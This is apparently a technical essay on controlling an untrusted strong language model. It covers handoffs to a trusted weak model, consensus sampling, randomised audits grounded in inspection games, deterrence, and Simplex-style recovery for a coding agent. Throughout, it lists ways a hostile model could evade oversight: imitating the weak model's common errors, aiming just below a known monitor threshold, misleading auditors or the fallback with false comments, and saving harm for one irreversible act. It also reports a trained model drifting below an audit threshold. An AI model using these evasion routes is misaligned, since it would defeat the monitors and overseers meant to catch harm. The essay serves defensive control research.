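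Emde and colleagues therefore let the limit grow with the answer's length. Their system releases an answer y of N tokens only if the chatbot's probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, and it abstains if several attempts all fail. Whatever the user asks, the probability of releasing y is then at most 2^(kN) × (number of attempts) × (the guide's probability of y). This bound is useful if the guide assigns the forbidden text a low enough probability. If the limit allows a factor of 4 per token and the guide assigns the text 1% per token on average, the bound shrinks by a factor of 25 with every extra token. If the guide assigns it 30% per token, the bound soon exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Insecure code is much closer to the second case, since most of its tokens are the same as in secure code.

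Another approach sets a fixed budget for how far a whole answer can diverge from the weak model. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses it to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books, with a weak model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the system blends the two models' distributions, staying as close to the strong model as the budget allows, and carries any unused budget forward to later tokens. It measures the blend's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the weak model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the blend's probability for a token and the weak model's. These divergences add up over the tokens, so the divergence of the whole answer cannot exceed the total budget.

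With a weak model of 1.8 billion parameters and a strong one of 70 billion, blending removed at least 75% of the excess copying. In the blended answers, 53% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 9% for the weak model alone. He and colleagues also tried two ways of switching between the models instead of blending them. One used the weak model at every token where the divergence exceeded the current budget. The other used the strong model until the whole budget was used up, then the weak model for the rest. Both gave a worse trade-off than blending.

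This method is unusually well suited to preventing copying. A strong model reciting a novel gives almost all the probability to each next word, while a model that was not trained on the novel gives the passage an extremely low probability. The budget can therefore be generous. Even the smallest budget tested, 0.1 per token, adds up to 20 over 200 tokens. With natural logarithms, that is enough to make an output almost certain even if the weak model would write it only once in 485 million attempts. The weak model would write a memorised page far less often than that, so the budget still blocks copying, but it could let through a plausible security hole, which is not so rare.

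### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a limit for whole answers that does not grow with length. Their method uses k models and assumes that at least m of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, one model chosen at random writes a complete answer y, and every model computes how likely it would have been to write y. The system then releases y with probability:

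(average of the m smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the procedure has released no answer after R rounds, it abstains. The theorem bounds the chance of a harmful answer at R times the average for the m safest models.

The proof starts with the chance that a round proposes an answer y, which is the average of the probabilities that all k models give it. Multiplying by the chance that y is then released cancels this average and leaves the average of the m smallest probabilities, which cannot be larger than the average over the m safest models, whichever they are. Summing over all harmful answers and at most R rounds gives the bound. Nobody has to define or recognise a harmful answer, which matters because some hidden messages and security flaws are provably hard to find by inspection.

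For a handoff there are two models and only the weak one is trusted, so k = 2 and m = 1. Let s(y) and w(y) now stand for the probabilities of a complete answer. Each round releases y with probability min(s(y), w(y)), and if all R rounds fail, the weak model answers. If the weak model alone would do harm with probability q, the rounds add at most Rq and the fallback at most q:

risk of the combination ≤ (R + 1) × q

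Suppose a coding request has three possible results: an ordinary answer, a better one that only a capable programmer would usually find, and a harmful one. With R = 1, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is 0.3 for the ordinary answer, 0.099 for the better one and 0.001 for the harmful one. These add up to 0.4, so the round fails 60% of the time, and the weak model then takes over. For comparison, the last column shows a simpler rule that hands over whenever s(y)/w(y) for the complete answer reaches 20.

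| Answer | Strong model | Weak model | Consensus, R = 1 | Consensus, unlimited rounds | Ratio limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Better | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.158 | 0.248 | 0.52 |
| Harmful | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |

Consensus sampling with one round cuts harm from 20% to 0.16% but loses most of the strong model's advantage in answer quality. The share of better answers rises from 9.9% to 15.8%, about a seventh of the way to the strong model's 50%. Even with unlimited rounds, it reaches only about 25%.

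A lemma in the paper implies that the procedure here is equivalent to drawing R + 1 answers from the weak model and letting the strong model influence only which of them the system releases. Because the weak model wrote all of these answers, the strong model can do little harm, but also little good. The strong model is most valuable where its answers differ from the weak model's, and the rule holds those answers back.

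The ratio limit looks much better in the table, since it keeps all the better answers and removes almost all the harm. It also guarantees that the total risk is at most 21 times the weak model's, or 2.1% here, because it releases an answer from the strong model only if s(y) is below 20 × w(y). A hostile model could approach that limit by producing the harmful answer just under 2% of the time. The operator chooses how large a multiple of the weak model's risk to accept. At H = 30, a risk of 2.1% means an expected loss of 0.63 of a completed task per request, compared with about 0.05 for the 0.16% risk under consensus sampling.

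No choice of multiple helps if the weak model is as unlikely to write the better answer as the harmful one. Suppose it would write the right repair for the login page once in 1,000 attempts, and the harmful version equally often. Any rule that caps an answer's probability at a multiple of the weak model's probability then sets the same cap for both. At a multiple of 2, the shop would get the right repair at most 0.2% of the time.

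Consensus sampling also needs the models to overlap, and the overlap between long texts can be tiny. Suppose the models write equally good code but differ in style. At each of 20 places there are two suitable wordings, and the strong model picks the first 70% of the time and the weak model 30%. The overlap at one place is 60%, but for the whole text it is only 6.5%. With 50 such places it is 0.3%, and a single round would almost always end in a handoff. Kalai and colleagues point out that real models may do better, because a good model tends to continue in the style a text began in. Still, they call low overlap a crucial limitation, and expect the method to work best on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas. A coding agent could use it more easily to decide whether to run a command than to write a whole file.

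Their own test used three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in pictures that looked normal. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling released none in 30 trials. It abstained on 37% of requests with one round and on none with four. The hostile source did not try to imitate the others, so the test only checked that the mechanism works.

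*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for abstaining too often and for letting unsafe models influence the result by giving safe answers very low probabilities. Its variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always answers, because it releases one of the rejected answers if every round fails. The paper assumes that most of the models are safe, and with one strong and one weak model the variant would be a poor choice. With R = 1 it would release whatever the round proposed, so the example above would end in harm 10% of the time. Letting the weak model answer avoids abstention without that risk. A hostile strong model can still force a handoff every time, but then the shop gets only the weak model's work.

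The bound applies to one answer at a time. If the weak model has a 0.1% chance of doing harm at each action, it would do harm in about 10% of jobs that take 100 actions. With R = 1, the bound for the combination on those jobs is 20%. The weak model's risk may also rise if earlier actions have left the files in a misleading state.

### What a hostile model controls, needs to know and gives up

The disagreement signal is the ratio s(v)/w(v), and a hostile strong model controls only s(v), the probability it gives to output v. The software samples from the same probabilities that it tests, so the model can lower the ratio for a harmful output only by producing that output less often. High confidence in a harmful output would get the model past a confidence trigger, but it raises this ratio.

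The strong model can also influence w(v), because the weak model reads the text so far. A strange choice early in a file can make a later harmful line seem likely to the weak model. A test on each token checks the two separately, and both may pass. A test on the complete output multiplies their probabilities, so the strange choice still lowers the total, as long as the weak model's probabilities are calculated starting from the original request.

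The strong model needs a good idea of what the weak model would find plausible to avoid a handoff. A capable model can probably predict a small public one fairly well, so the operator has a reason to keep the weak model private. Kalai and colleagues reason similarly when they suggest accepting answers more readily than the worst case allows, since an adversary who knows nothing about the trusted models may have little overlap with them. The bound of R + 1 holds even if a hostile model knows the weak model perfectly.

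Handing over when the models disagree stops the strong model from doing harm that the weak model would be very unlikely to do. This restricts the strong model severely if the harm requires expertise, such as designing a weapon or a new kind of cyberattack, but only mildly if the harm looks like a common mistake. Suppose the weak model fails to limit password attempts in 6% of its login pages. The strong model could leave out the limit every time without triggering CleanGen, because it would be only about 17 times as likely as the weak model to do so. Consensus sampling with one round would keep the rate below 12%.

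The weak model's own errors determine how much deliberate harm can pass as accidental, and errors that both models share produce no disagreement. If better training halved the rate at which the weak model forgets the limit, to 3%, CleanGen's ratio would rise to about 33 and the trigger would fire. The cap under consensus sampling would fall to 6%.

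## Spending a fixed budget of audits

An auditor examines what an output does, so an audit can catch a harmful edit that looks like one of the weak model's ordinary mistakes. For the web shop, the auditor might be a security engineer who spends an hour testing one edit to the login code. The shop can't do that for every edit, so it has to choose which to audit.

Three things define an audit policy: the share q of outputs that the operator audits, the chance d that an audit of a harmful output finds the harm, and whether audits happen before or after release. If an audit finds harm before release, the weak model can redo the work and prevent the harm. An audit after release can only limit the damage, but it doesn't delay the other work.

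Random auditing before release stops a harmful output with probability qd. With q = 0.05 and d = 0.8, this is 4%, so in the 10,000-task example 500 audits would stop about four of the 100 harms, while the monitor stopped 90. Audits reduce usefulness very little, because the weak model takes over only after a careful check finds harm. But stopping 4% of harms doesn't justify random audits unless they also discourage harm or reveal that the strong model is unsafe.

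### Why the choice has to be random

Game theorists began to study limited inspections during Cold War arms control talks. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyses an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the later work, which also covers accounting, insurance and pollution.

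No fixed plan works in these games. If the inspector always checks on Mondays, the other side, called the inspectee, breaks the rules on Tuesdays. If the inspector switches to Tuesdays, the inspectee switches to Mondays. The inspector can avoid being predictable only by choosing days at random.

The right probability depends on what the inspectee can observe. In Dresher's game, the inspector has m inspections for n periods, and the inspectee sees each inspection and breaks the rules at most once. Suppose a violation is worth 1 to the inspectee if it succeeds and −1 if the inspector catches it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows that the inspector should check the current period with probability:

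p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

Here s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m of n periods. With two periods and one inspection, p is 1/3, which is below 1/2 because inspecting the first period leaves the second uninspected, and the inspectee knows it. The inspectee gains 1/3 on average. It would only break even if it couldn't see inspections, because the inspector could then choose either period with equal probability.

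The web shop therefore has a reason not to show the strong model which outputs it has audited. It can also avoid running out of audits by deciding at random, separately for each output, whether to audit it. With 10,000 outputs and q = 0.05, the number of audits will usually fall between about 455 and 545, so the budget is still predictable.

Von Stengel also found that the inspector's best probabilities don't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already got away with. This is useful to an operator, who doesn't know what harm the unchecked outputs contain.

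### When misbehaviour stops paying

Audits can prevent harm without finding any if the expected penalty for causing it exceeds the gain. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses the example of ticket inspections on public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, dodging the fare loses money on average once inspectors check more than one passenger in 20.

Let g be the gain from a harmful act that goes undetected, and L the loss if an audit finds it. The act is then worth (1 − qd)g − qdL on average, which is negative when:

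qd > g/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 9, the right-hand side is 0.1. If audits find half of the harm they examine, the operator has to audit more than 20% of outputs. If they find a quarter, the operator has to audit more than 40%, and if they find less than a tenth, even auditing every output is not enough. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, which would lower d.

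Wrong accusations weaken deterrence too, because they punish good behaviour. If audits wrongly condemn 10% of the harmless outputs they examine, and the accused loses 9 in those cases as well, the required audit rate rises from 20% to about 24%.

A heavier penalty can replace some of the audits. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. Since catching offenders is expensive, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing those it catches more heavily. In the example above, raising L from 9 to 99 cuts the required audit rate from 20% to 2%.

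Rewards for passing an audit can also help. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) showed that, under very general conditions, a tax authority should audit some returns at random and reward the taxpayers it finds honest. In the formula, such a reward has the same effect as adding its value to L, because an offender who is caught also loses the reward.

Severe penalties also harm whoever imposes them. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) describes a hospital that checks whether staff open patients' records without good reason. High fines would discourage snooping but could create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. In the paper's model, the hospital therefore chooses the audit rates and the size of the punishment together. The most severe penalty for an AI model might be to stop using it, but the operator would then lose its useful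 work.

Blocki and colleagues also let the audit rate vary between targets, because some are worth more to an attacker than others. Suppose a security hole in the login code is worth 4 to an attacker and one elsewhere is worth 1, with L = 9 and d = 0.5. The shop then has to audit about 62% of login edits but only 20% of the rest. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to cover several auditors who can each check only some targets, and lets the punishment differ between targets.

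Raising the penalty can fail if the auditor is free to cut back on audits. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that writes answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. Let C be the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, c the cost of an audit and F the cost of a false accusation. In equilibrium, the share of good answers is:

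(C − c)/(C + F)

The solver's penalty does not appear in this formula. Raising it reduces the number of audits but leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. With C = 10, c = 1 and F = 0, 90% of answers are good whether the penalty is mild or severe. If the share of bad answers fell below 10%, auditing would no longer be worthwhile, so the auditor would stop checking and bad answers would become more common again.

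The operator can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector credibly commits to random inspections, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. For the web shop, this means auditing 5% of outputs even after hundreds of audits have found nothing.

### Does deterrence work on a model?

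Deterrence can work on a dishonest user, who may lose an account or face prosecution. It can't prevent honest mistakes, because nobody chooses to make them. Whether it works on a hostile strong model depends on what could serve as a penalty and whether the model takes it into account.

During training, a penalty can work without any such calculation. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. When an audit finds a bad answer, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make similar answers less likely.

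In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used this kind of penalty to test Becker's argument. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write answers that a flawed scoring model would rate highly. They audited some of the answers, replacing the flawed model's scores with those of two better scoring models and fining answers that the flawed model had overrated by too much. Whenever they made audits rarer, they raised the fine in proportion, so the expected fine stayed the same and Becker's theory predicted equal deterrence.

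Frequent mild audits worked better. The table shows how often judge models preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training.

| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few huge fines dominate each update to the weights and make training erratic. That effect comes from how training works, so we can infer little from it about how a model would respond to a threat.

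Training can also spread the effect of an audit to outputs that nobody checks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model could earn rewards for wrong answers because an automatic check covered only the last two digits. The model got 97.2% of answers right when the researchers used audits of every accepted answer to correct the training, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

A model in everyday use usually has fixed weights, so an audit has no immediate effect on it. Deterrence then depends on the model expecting consequences such as retraining or replacement and preferring to avoid them. If it cares only about the result of the current task, L is zero and no audit rate will deter it. If it expects a newer model to replace it next month anyway, L may be small. It may also value a harmful act so highly that no realistic penalty outweighs it.

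*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines the related idea of hiding from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned system might then behave well in case the task is a test, or it might misbehave on a test it mistakes for a real task, and so reveal that it is misaligned. This too works only on a system that weighs the consequences of its actions.

The operator has no reliable way to measure g or L for a hostile model, so the deterrence condition can't show that a particular audit rate is safe. It makes more sense to choose the rate based on what the audits will catch and reveal, and to treat any deterrence as a bonus.

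### Many harmful acts or one

Even if audits stop few harmful outputs, they can reveal that a model keeps producing them. If it commits N harmful acts and the operator audits at random, the chance that all of them escape detection is:

(1 − qd)^N

With q = 0.05 and d = 0.8, a single harmful act escapes with probability 0.96, and fifty all escape with probability of about 0.13. Random audits are therefore quite good at exposing a model that adds security holes week after week, but almost useless against one that behaves well until it can do irreversible damage in a single act.

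Detection can also come late. At these rates, an average of 24 harmful acts get through before an audit catches one. Fixing only that edit prevents one harm, but the operator may prevent many more by searching the earlier work for similar flaws or by no longer using the strong model for login code.

But a single finding doesn't prove that the model is hostile. In the 10,000-task example, the audits would find about four of the 100 harms even if all of them were honest mistakes. Replacing the strong model after the first finding would lose much of its useful work on weak evidence. The auditor should first try to learn why the harm occurred, for instance by giving the model the same request again or checking whether the affected files have something in common.

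Audits that find nothing are also informative if the outputs were chosen at random. The earlier figure of 299 clean outputs, for 95% confidence that at most 1% are harmful, holds only if audits never miss a harmful output. If they miss a fifth, the number rises to 373. Clean audits of the outputs that a monitor rates as most suspicious don't support the same conclusion about the rest.

Audits can provide information about the model after release as well as before. A later audit lets the auditor see how the code behaves in use and check several edits together, which may raise d, but harm builds up in the meantime. Avenhaus analyses inspections where the violator's gain grows with the time until detection. If a hole in the login code is worth 1 a day to an attacker and the penalty is 9, a check that always finds it within nine days leaves no profit. The shop's customers would still be exposed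 for up to nine days, and if the harm is irreversible, only an audit before release can prevent it.

### Random checks or the highest scores

The operator can audit the outputs with the highest suspicion scores instead of a random sample. If the scores are any good, this finds many more honest mistakes. In the 10,000-task example, auditing the 585 flagged tasks would find 72 harms at d = 0.8, while auditing 585 random tasks would find about five.

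*ReDAct* compares the two approaches experimentally, although it passes work up to a stronger model and involves no safety audits. It sets a budget of five calls to the large model per episode (one attempt at a task). This budget is a target average, not a strict limit, and the actual average on simulated household tasks was between 2.7 and 3.7.

One small model completed 68.3% of these tasks alone. The success rate was 80.8% when GPT-5.2 took over the steps where the small model was least sure, and 77.0% when GPT-5.2 took over random steps with almost the same number of calls. Random calls thus achieved about 70% of the improvement from targeted calls. This result probably overstates the value of random audits, because a stronger model can improve many different steps, while an audit prevents harm only if it examines a harmful output.

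The experiment also showed two drawbacks of following the scores. Calls clustered late in an episode, because the small model became less sure as it went further wrong. An auditor of a coding agent who followed such scores might arrive after the important mistake. Late calls were also more expensive, because the large model had to read a longer history. A similar number of calls cost $8.51 when they followed the scores and $6.46 when they were made at random. An operator should therefore set the budget in money or working hours rather than in checks.

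There can also be more high-scoring cases than auditors can review. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study regulators who use AI to flag violations for human review. They argue that when reviewers are scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, and more monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring violations.

The biggest weakness of auditing only the highest-scoring outputs is that low-scoring outputs are certain to escape. If a hostile model caused all 100 harms with outputs that the monitor rates as harmless, these audits would find none of them. Auditing 500 outputs at random would have less than a 2% chance of missing all 100.

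Training can push a model towards unaudited outputs even if the model has no hostile aims. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only the answers that one scoring model rated much higher than another did. Each of these audits improved the trained model about as much as a random audit did. But there were 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The margin of error for the difference just includes zero, so this is only a first sign that the model was learning to stay below the threshold. Changes in the model's answers also made the two scoring models disagree more often, which raised the share of audited answers from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

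Splitting the budget gives some of both benefits. If the web shop audits the 250 highest-scoring edits and 250 random ones, the chance that 100 well-hidden harms all escape is about 13%. The shop can also vary the random rate by type of work. If 1,000 of the 10,000 edits affect logins, 500 audits can cover 23% of those and 3% of the rest. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about an organisation that hands out money and can check only some of the claimants. The organisation's best policy combines targeted random audits with changes to how much claimants receive.

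### What the strong model can still influence

A hostile strong model may be able to lower d, because it controls much of what the auditor examines. It might make harm harder to recognise or give the auditor a misleading account of its work. It can't change q if separate software makes the random draw. Dresher warned in 1962 that an inspectee may tamper with the items from which the inspector draws a sample. According to Avenhaus and colleagues, this possibility of manipulation turns inspection from a statistical problem into a game.

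The operator can respond by running the tests independently, ignoring the model's explanations, and auditing the finished program as well as individual edits. The operator can't easily know in advance how much these measures raise d. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives the best audit policies against people who misreport information, leaves unreliable or incomplete audits as an open problem.

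To avoid detection, the strong model would need to know which outputs the operator will audit. If the software draws the audit sample only after the outputs are final, the model can't find out in time. In real inspections, the people being inspected can sometimes tell in time. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the city's ticket inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

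The audit rate doesn't have to be secret. Blocki and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the audit policy, and choose the policy that works best under that assumption. A monitor's threshold does need to be secret, because a model that knows the threshold can aim just below it.

Random audits limit how often a hostile model can act without being caught, but not how much damage each act does. If each harmful act has a 4% chance of being caught (qd = 0.04), the model can commit at most two and still have at least a 90% chance of escaping detection.

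To guard against a single large harm, the operator can list the irreversible actions in advance, such as deleting the customer database, and have the agent software hold each one for an audit. If 50 of the 10,000 actions are on the list, the other 450 of the 500 audits can cover about 4.5% of the remaining actions at random. If an audit catches a harmful action with probability d = 0.8, the chance that a harmful action on the list escapes falls from 96% under purely random auditing to 20%, and only better audits can reduce it further.

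## Whether the weak model can still recover after taking over

A trigger can fire before any harm has occurred and still be too late, because the strong model may already have created a situation from which the weak model can't recover. Engineers who build aircraft and robots have faced the same problem for decades, and the Simplex architecture is one of their main solutions.

### Switching while the car can still brake

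In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs a machine most of the time. A decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when the machine is about to become unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a human, a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

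The decision module has to hand over control before the system breaks a safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines the recoverable set as the safe states from which the simple controller can keep the system inside that set from then on. A car moving at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away has not crashed yet, but it is no longer in the recoverable set.

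Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 20²/10 = 40 metres. But switching at 40 metres would be too late if the decision module checks only every half second. If the car can accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, it could cover another 10.4 metres before the next check and reach a speed of 21.5, from which it needs 46.2 metres to stop. The switching condition is therefore:

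hand over if any state the system could reach before the next check is outside the recoverable set

Here that means switching at about 57 metres, nearly three seconds before the car would hit the wall at its current speed.

If better brakes slowed the car by 8 metres per second every second, 39 metres would be enough, so the switch could come later. A more capable fallback therefore leaves the main controller in charge for longer, and a weak model that is good at repairing unfinished work could make the system more useful even in tasks where it never takes over. Conversely, underestimating the recoverable set makes the system switch too early, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They reduce this problem by letting the decision module choose among several fallback controllers.

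The rule for returning control to the strong model needs a wider margin than the rule for taking it away. If the two were the same, the car's main controller would regain control as soon as the brakes had slowed the car slightly, and could then speed up and trigger the brakes again. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by returning control only when the system would stay recoverable for several control periods, whatever the main controller did. With a margin of four half-second periods, the car would first have to slow to about 2 metres per second. Other systems keep the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person reviewing the problem.

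### When the fallback is unproven or the main controller is hostile

Proving in advance that the fallback controller is safe can be very hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check while the system is running. Whenever the main controller proposes a command, the fallback controller proposes a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere the machine can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the machine carries out the command and the module stores the rest of the plan. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine follows the plan stored earlier.

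As long as the first stored plan is safe and the module never accepts an unsafe one, a safe plan is always available, so both controllers can be wrong without causing an accident. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks alone steered two aircraft into each other. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. But the method needs an accurate model of how the machine behaves, and a fallback that is bad at finding safe plans will cause many unnecessary handoffs.

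*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) applied Simplex to a main controller infected by malware. The motivation was Stuxnet, which drove industrial motors outside their safe speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. *S3A* put the safety controller and the decision module on separate trusted hardware, so that even malware with full administrative control of the main computer could not alter them. The hardware also measured how long the control program took to run, and in tests on a balancing pendulum it detected intrusions that changed this time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. The system could then switch to the safety controller before the pendulum moved abnormally. If the timing check missed an intrusion, the ordinary Simplex rule would still protect the machine.

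In an AI system, the operator can reproduce the separate hardware by running the trigger, the weak model and the tests where the strong model cannot access them. The timing check has no obvious counterpart, because it relies on programs that take almost the same time on every run, and a language model's running time varies with every request.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, even if it is hostile. Every action must pass through the gate, and before each step the gate must produce a set of permitted actions that contains only actions from which the fallback can recover. The probability of a safety violation is then at most the sum of the probabilities that the set is wrong at each step, plus the risk remaining in the fallback's own safety proof.

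Testing each proposed action separately is weaker, because the main controller can try again after a rejection. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after 50. This can happen without hostile intent, since many AI systems generate several candidates and use the first that passes.

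### A half-finished program

Suppose the strong model is converting the web shop's customer accounts to a new format. It has converted the records and rewritten half of the code that reads them when a monitor flags its next edit, and the weak model takes over. Nobody has stolen any data, but customers can't log in, because the old code can't read the new records and the new code isn't finished. If the weak model can't complete the work and nobody kept a copy of the old records, it has taken over too late to get logins working again.

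Distance and speed are enough to calculate whether a car can stop, but there is no agreed set of measurements for a half-finished program. Its state includes the files, the database, any messages already sent, and the assumptions later code will make about earlier code. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures of AI agents are too open-ended for designers to list in advance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a gate for agents' changes to cloud systems, accepts that judgements about what a change means remain probabilistic, whereas classic Simplex systems enforce formal limits. Engineers still build on Simplex for machines with learned components, as in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), but *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*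 (2026) calls adapting it to language models an open question.

Nor can anyone prove that a weak language model will finish the conversion correctly. Tests can show how often it succeeds on similar jobs, but only if they can tell a recoverable program from an unrecoverable one. A second theorem by Wan and colleagues shows how much this matters. Suppose one version of the half-finished code is sound and another contains a security hole, so that continuing is safe only in the first. If the total variation distance between the check's results on the two versions is at most δ, then:

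chance of wrongly continuing with the flawed version ≥ chance of continuing with the sound version − δ

If δ is 0.1 and the operator wants work to continue on sound code at least 90% of the time, work will also continue on flawed code at least 80% of the time. The operator can't avoid this trade-off by choosing the threshold more carefully, and needs a check that distinguishes the two versions better.

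The weak model also has to read what the strong model wrote. The strong model may have left a comment falsely claiming that another file limits password attempts, and the weak model may then leave the limit out. In the car, the main controller affects the position and speed that the fallback inherits, but it can't stop the brakes from working by making a false claim. Withholding the strong model's transcript and summaries removes part of the strong model's influence, but the weak model still has to read the code.

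An operator can often undo changes to software, which is an advantage over cars. The shop can keep the old login page and a copy of the old records until the new version passes its tests. This does the same job as the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, and it works even if the weak model can't finish the conversion. The agent software has to block any action that would destroy the copy. A backup doesn't help with actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending customers' data to a stranger.

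For riskier steps, the operator could also rehearse the handoff. The software would apply the strong model's proposed action to a copy of the system, let the weak model try to restore a working login page, and allow the action on the real system only if the weak model succeeded. Success would be good evidence that the weak model could recover from crashes and lost data, but weaker evidence that it could fix hidden security holes, because a login page can work normally while it still has one.

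*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) shows that recovery can be a useful idea even without a formal state. They trained a guardrail to use an AI model's internal representation of the situation to predict where an agent's actions were leading, and to replace risky actions with safer ones. In simulated driving and online shopping, it steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their performance on the task. Those outcomes make good training signals because they are easy to recognise in a simulator, whereas a security hole that nobody notices for a year provides no such signal.

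### Places that are difficult for both models

The weak model can also fail because the work is too hard for it, even if everything it inherits is sound. Gan and colleagues use this to explain why pairs of models with frequent handoffs tended to do worse.

The correlation alone doesn't establish this. It was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks, with only nine pairs of models to compare on each. Handoff rates were consistently high when Qwen was the guide, so a weakness of that guide could explain much of the pattern. A difficult benchmark or a poor base model could also cause both frequent handoffs and low scores.

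Their test of capping handoffs at 15% of tokens is better evidence about cause, because it changed the number of handoffs without changing the models. On maths problems, the cap lowered accuracy in all four pairs tested, including from 67% to 58% in the best pair. So the extra handoffs were probably helping on balance, even in pairs that did badly overall. A high handoff rate is therefore a reason to test whether the weak model can do the work. Gan and colleagues suggest that a small sample of tasks is enough to measure the rate.

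Their own remedy, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities instead of replacing one with the other. It applies when the strong model's top probability, s₁, is below 0.4. Let w₁ be the weak model's top probability, and let b be the probability that the strong model gives to the weak model's favourite token. The system chooses the token with the highest value of:

α × w(v) + (1 − α) × s(v), where α = w₁/(s₁ + w₁) + 0.1 × b, up to a maximum of 1

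The weak model therefore has more influence when it is confident and the strong model is not. The measured benefit is small. The largest reported improvement over ordinary handoffs is 50%, from 10 to 15 successes in 100 safety prompts. On the full benchmarks, none of the nine combinations tested gained more than two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

BlendIn is a poor choice if the strong model may be hostile. Suppose neither model gives the other's favourite token any probability. The weak model's favourite then scores w₁²/(s₁ + w₁) and the strong model's scores s₁²/(s₁ + w₁), so BlendIn always picks the more confident model's token. If the strong model gives a harmful token 39% and the weak model gives its top token 20%, BlendIn picks the harmful token, whereas a full handoff would have replaced it. Using a suspicion score as the trigger would make the problem worse,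 because the strong model could be 95% confident when the blending starts.

Blending is easier to defend when the weak model's probabilities limit the result, as they do in the budget method used against copying. Even then, limiting the probabilities doesn't ensure that the mixture makes sense. Similarly, in control engineering, Jäger and colleagues say that a mixture of two controllers is harder to prove safe than a switch, partly because their commands can cancel each other out. In a program, one model might keep login sessions in a database and the other in the customer's browser, and code that does half of each may not work.

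### Why the first tokens matter most

An early token can decide what kind of answer follows. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in speculative decoding. In their setup, the trusted model is the large one, which checks the small model's drafts. To save time, some systems relax the check and accept drafts the large model would normally reject.

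Relaxed checking weakened safety more than it weakened maths or coding. When Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed methods with two Qwen models, the systems kept an average of about 74% of the large model's advantage over the small one on tests of resistance to attacks, but about 90% on maths and coding.

Their theorem explains why position matters:

change in the average score ≤ Σ Dₜ × Iₜ

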